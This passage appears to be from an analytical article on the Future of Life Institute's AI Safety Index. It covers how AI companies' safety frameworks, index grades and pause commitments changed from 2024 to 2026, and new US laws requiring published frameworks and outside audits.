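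The penalty could lower a company's overall score by only about 0.05. That could have changed the overall grade only for Meta, whose score of 0.65 was just short of a D-. But Meta scored zero for transparency, so the panel may have given it straight Fs in that category, which no penalty could lower.

### Public statements and later surveys

When the index came out, TIME asked the companies for comment. Five did not respond, and the magazine could not reach Zhipu AI. For an article published on 13 December 2024, IEEE Spectrum also asked all six for comment, and only Google DeepMind replied, saying that its approach to safety went beyond what the index captured. That is probably true of every company, because the index was based mainly on public documents, but it doesn't answer the panel's complaint that Google DeepMind's framework was too thin for outsiders to judge.

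In July 2025, Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, made a similar complaint about Google DeepMind, saying that it made few solid commitments and had released its Gemini 2.5 model without sharing safety information. A spokesperson told TIME that Google DeepMind was committed to developing AI safely and securely. OpenAI and Google gave statements to The Independent about the December 2025 edition of the index.

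The most specific objection came from Mistral, a French company that FLI first graded in July 2026. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers build in whatever safety controls they need. This may be a fair objection to how FLI grades a model's built-in safeguards. It does less to excuse Mistral's F for safety frameworks, because a company that publishes weights can still write a framework covering those releases, as Meta has done.

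More companies now answer the survey. Five of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition took part (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Meta was the only American company that did not (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). In 2026 Meta answered, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). xAI, which had answered the earlier surveys, did not.

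Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As head of FLI, he is not a neutral judge of the survey's influence, and a company can fill in a survey without changing its framework. FLI itself cites approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU when explaining why the companies have published fuller frameworks.

### The frameworks since 2024

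Meta published its first framework in early February 2025, days before the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft by the summit. Zhipu AI missed the deadline and still had no framework in June 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts Meta and xAI among nine companies whose policies include capability thresholds.

The table shows the versions that the Future of Life Institute gave its panel in June 2026, and any outside audit they provide for.

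| Company | Latest framework | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (29 April 2026) and Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | Yearly review of whether it followed its procedures |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (15 April 2025) | Regular audits of security controls |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (17 April 2026) | None described |
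| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (7 April 2026) | None described |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (20 August 2025) | None described |
| Z.ai | None | None |

Some revisions address faults the 2024 panel found. One panellist had asked for a more precise definition of catastrophe. OpenAI now counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, whereas its earlier version used the phrase "many individuals". Its figure for economic damage has not changed. Anthropic's new compliance framework has a much lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in damage. xAI uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. Google DeepMind distinguishes severe harm from harm that is significant but not severe, without defining either in detail.

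The frameworks also cover more dangers. Anthropic's new documents include a threshold for a model that helps experts develop a new kind of weapon, which its 2024 policy lacked. The compliance framework has two levels each for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and sabotage or loss of control, though Anthropic calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. Google DeepMind has extended its biological threshold to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and added one for manipulation. It has introduced a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe.

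Google DeepMind has also become more specific about security. In 2024 it described five levels of protection but did not say which one a dangerous capability would require. It now recommends a level for each capability threshold. The lowest recommended level applies to weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and the highest to models that could automate AI research. These levels are still not commitments, and they refer to the goals of a security scheme by the research organisation RAND rather than to its concrete measures.

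Meta's framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It rates a model's risk as "moderate or lower," "high," or "critical." For cyberattacks, Meta bases the ratings partly on scores on sets of hacking challenges, but it discloses no score thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The test descriptions that the 2024 panel saw did not mention removing the model's safeguards, a weakness the framework addresses. If Meta publishes a model's weights, the safeguards are supposed to withstand realistic attackers who train the model further. Meta's Chief AI Officer approves each release.

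xAI's framework has numerical thresholds but doesn't connect them to action. xAI tests its models' knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry with questions that it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. However, it does not explain which safeguards a bad result would trigger or who would decide on a release. It also notes that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a test has identified. The 2026 reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

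Z.ai has signed Chinese industry commitments drawn up by a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The commitments ask companies to assess how people might misuse their AI systems and to appoint a leader responsible for safety. One reviewer dismissed them as generic.

### Later grades

FLI has published three more editions of the index. For the July 2025 edition, it took the safety framework grades from SaferAI instead of its own panel (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). The table therefore shows SaferAI's scores for that month, as reported by TIME. They differ by up to two percentage points from those in Stelling and colleagues' paper.

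| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 (SaferAI) | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | 35% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D- | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | F | 22% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | 18% | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | F | No framework | D- | D- |

All six grades have risen since 2024, but FLI has changed too much about the index for the table to measure progress reliably. Only four of the original seven panellists graded the July 2026 edition: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell. FLI has also replaced the eight indicators in this domain with four broader ones from SaferAI, which cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The whole index had 42 indicators in 2024, 34 in July 2025 and 37 in July 2026.

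The panel also seems to have become more lenient about external oversight. Under the 2024 scale, a company needed some external oversight to get a C. In July 2026, Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a C-, although neither framework describes an internal or external audit. On a strict reading of the old scale, both would probably have stayed in the D range.

Comparisons within a single edition are safer. The three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had the same grade in December 2025, but by July 2026 they ranked in that order, as they had in 2024. The panel considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, as it had in 2024. xAI's grade had dropped a step since December, although the company had not changed its framework, while Meta had published a new one and moved up.

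### Weaker promises to pause

Despite the higher grades, the 2026 panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The provisions FLI summarised for the panel support the panel's finding better for some companies than for others.

The evidence is strongest for Anthropic. In 2024 it promised to hold off training more powerful models until the required security was in place, though a footnote allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. The current policy gives competitors a larger role. Anthropic may now consider how a model's capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs when it justifies going ahead. If that comparison is a major factor, the board and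 the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the decision. This is a real check, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance. Anthropic also promises less for itself than it recommends for the industry. It says developers should make a strong case that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For its own models, it commits to more limited steps, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections against known types of weapon.

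OpenAI has weakened its promise. It may now relax its safeguards if other developers' models have already raised the risk. If it does, it must acknowledge this publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the others'. Its framework still includes a halt to development for models that reach the critical level.

One reviewer found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. The company still promises not to release a model until "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. But the framework does not identify that body, and FLI could not tell who at the company could stop a release independently of its executives. The change may be smaller than this finding suggests, because the 2024 version already let Google DeepMind adopt "additional protocols" instead of pausing.

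The criticism of Meta has the least support. In its published comments, the panel said only that the company had backslid, without explaining how. Meta had no framework in 2024, so the criticism must concern changes made since the first version, from February 2025. The current framework still has a critical level for models that would be dangerous to develop further.

In a comment on the Future of Life Institute's page for the 2026 edition, Stuart Russell went further than the panel, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates what the frameworks allow, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind still set conditions for release, and Anthropic requires extra approval when it relies on comparisons with competitors. Russell is right, however, that the conditions leave more to the companies' own judgement than before.

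The companies' public positions suggest why they changed course. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But according to FLI, they would stop only if other well-funded companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Their proposals do not define what would start or end a pause.

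The companies have a serious argument for this position, since one that stops alone may lose customers and researchers to less careful competitors without making the world safer. If a similar model is already available, one more may also add little risk. The reviewers answered that if every company waits for the others, nobody stops, and all of them have a reason to lower their standards. Judging risk by comparison also has the same weakness as an undated baseline, because the reference point shifts with every release. The companies' argument is most convincing when a competitor is about to release an equally capable model, and much less so for the company in the lead, which is also the most likely to reach a new danger first.

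Anthropic's grade rose even though its pause commitments got weaker. Pausing is only one part of a framework, and FLI let the reviewers decide how much weight to give each part. They credited Anthropic for its detailed definitions, thresholds and threat models, and for having outsiders review its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. FLI still recommended that Anthropic restore its earlier pause commitments.

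### Legal duties and outside auditors

Nothing in the index's 2024 grading sheet suggested that a company would break the law by ignoring its own framework. California's SB 53 now requires large developers of the most advanced models to write and publish a framework, put it into practice and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain similar requirements. Some of these laws were in force when FLI prepared the 2026 edition, and others were due to take effect.

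Under these laws, a company must describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the provisions that FLI quotes let companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards, so making these commitments binding may also encourage companies to commit to less.

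Anthropic now has separate documents for its different obligations. Its compliance framework uses figures close to the legal definition of "catastrophic risk", while its Responsible Scaling Policy uses the term only for the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence. The compliance framework mainly covers models Anthropic releases to outside users and includes only some internal uses.

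The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to set measurable limits on risk and to use those limits to make decisions about developing and releasing models. They also agree to put someone in charge of checking the company's risk management and reporting to the board, with help from external auditors where appropriate.

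Audits remain the weakest part of the frameworks. FLI's grading sheet describes Anthropic's yearly review of its procedures as a positive change, but the company's October 2024 policy already contained almost the same promise. The audits in OpenAI's current framework cover security controls, while those in the earlier version also covered its tests for dangerous capabilities. The Illinois law goes further than either company by requiring a yearly independent audit of whether a developer complies with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework.

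Illinois also requires the auditor to be competent for the task and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. If the law covers Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, they will have a duty that none of their frameworks mentions.
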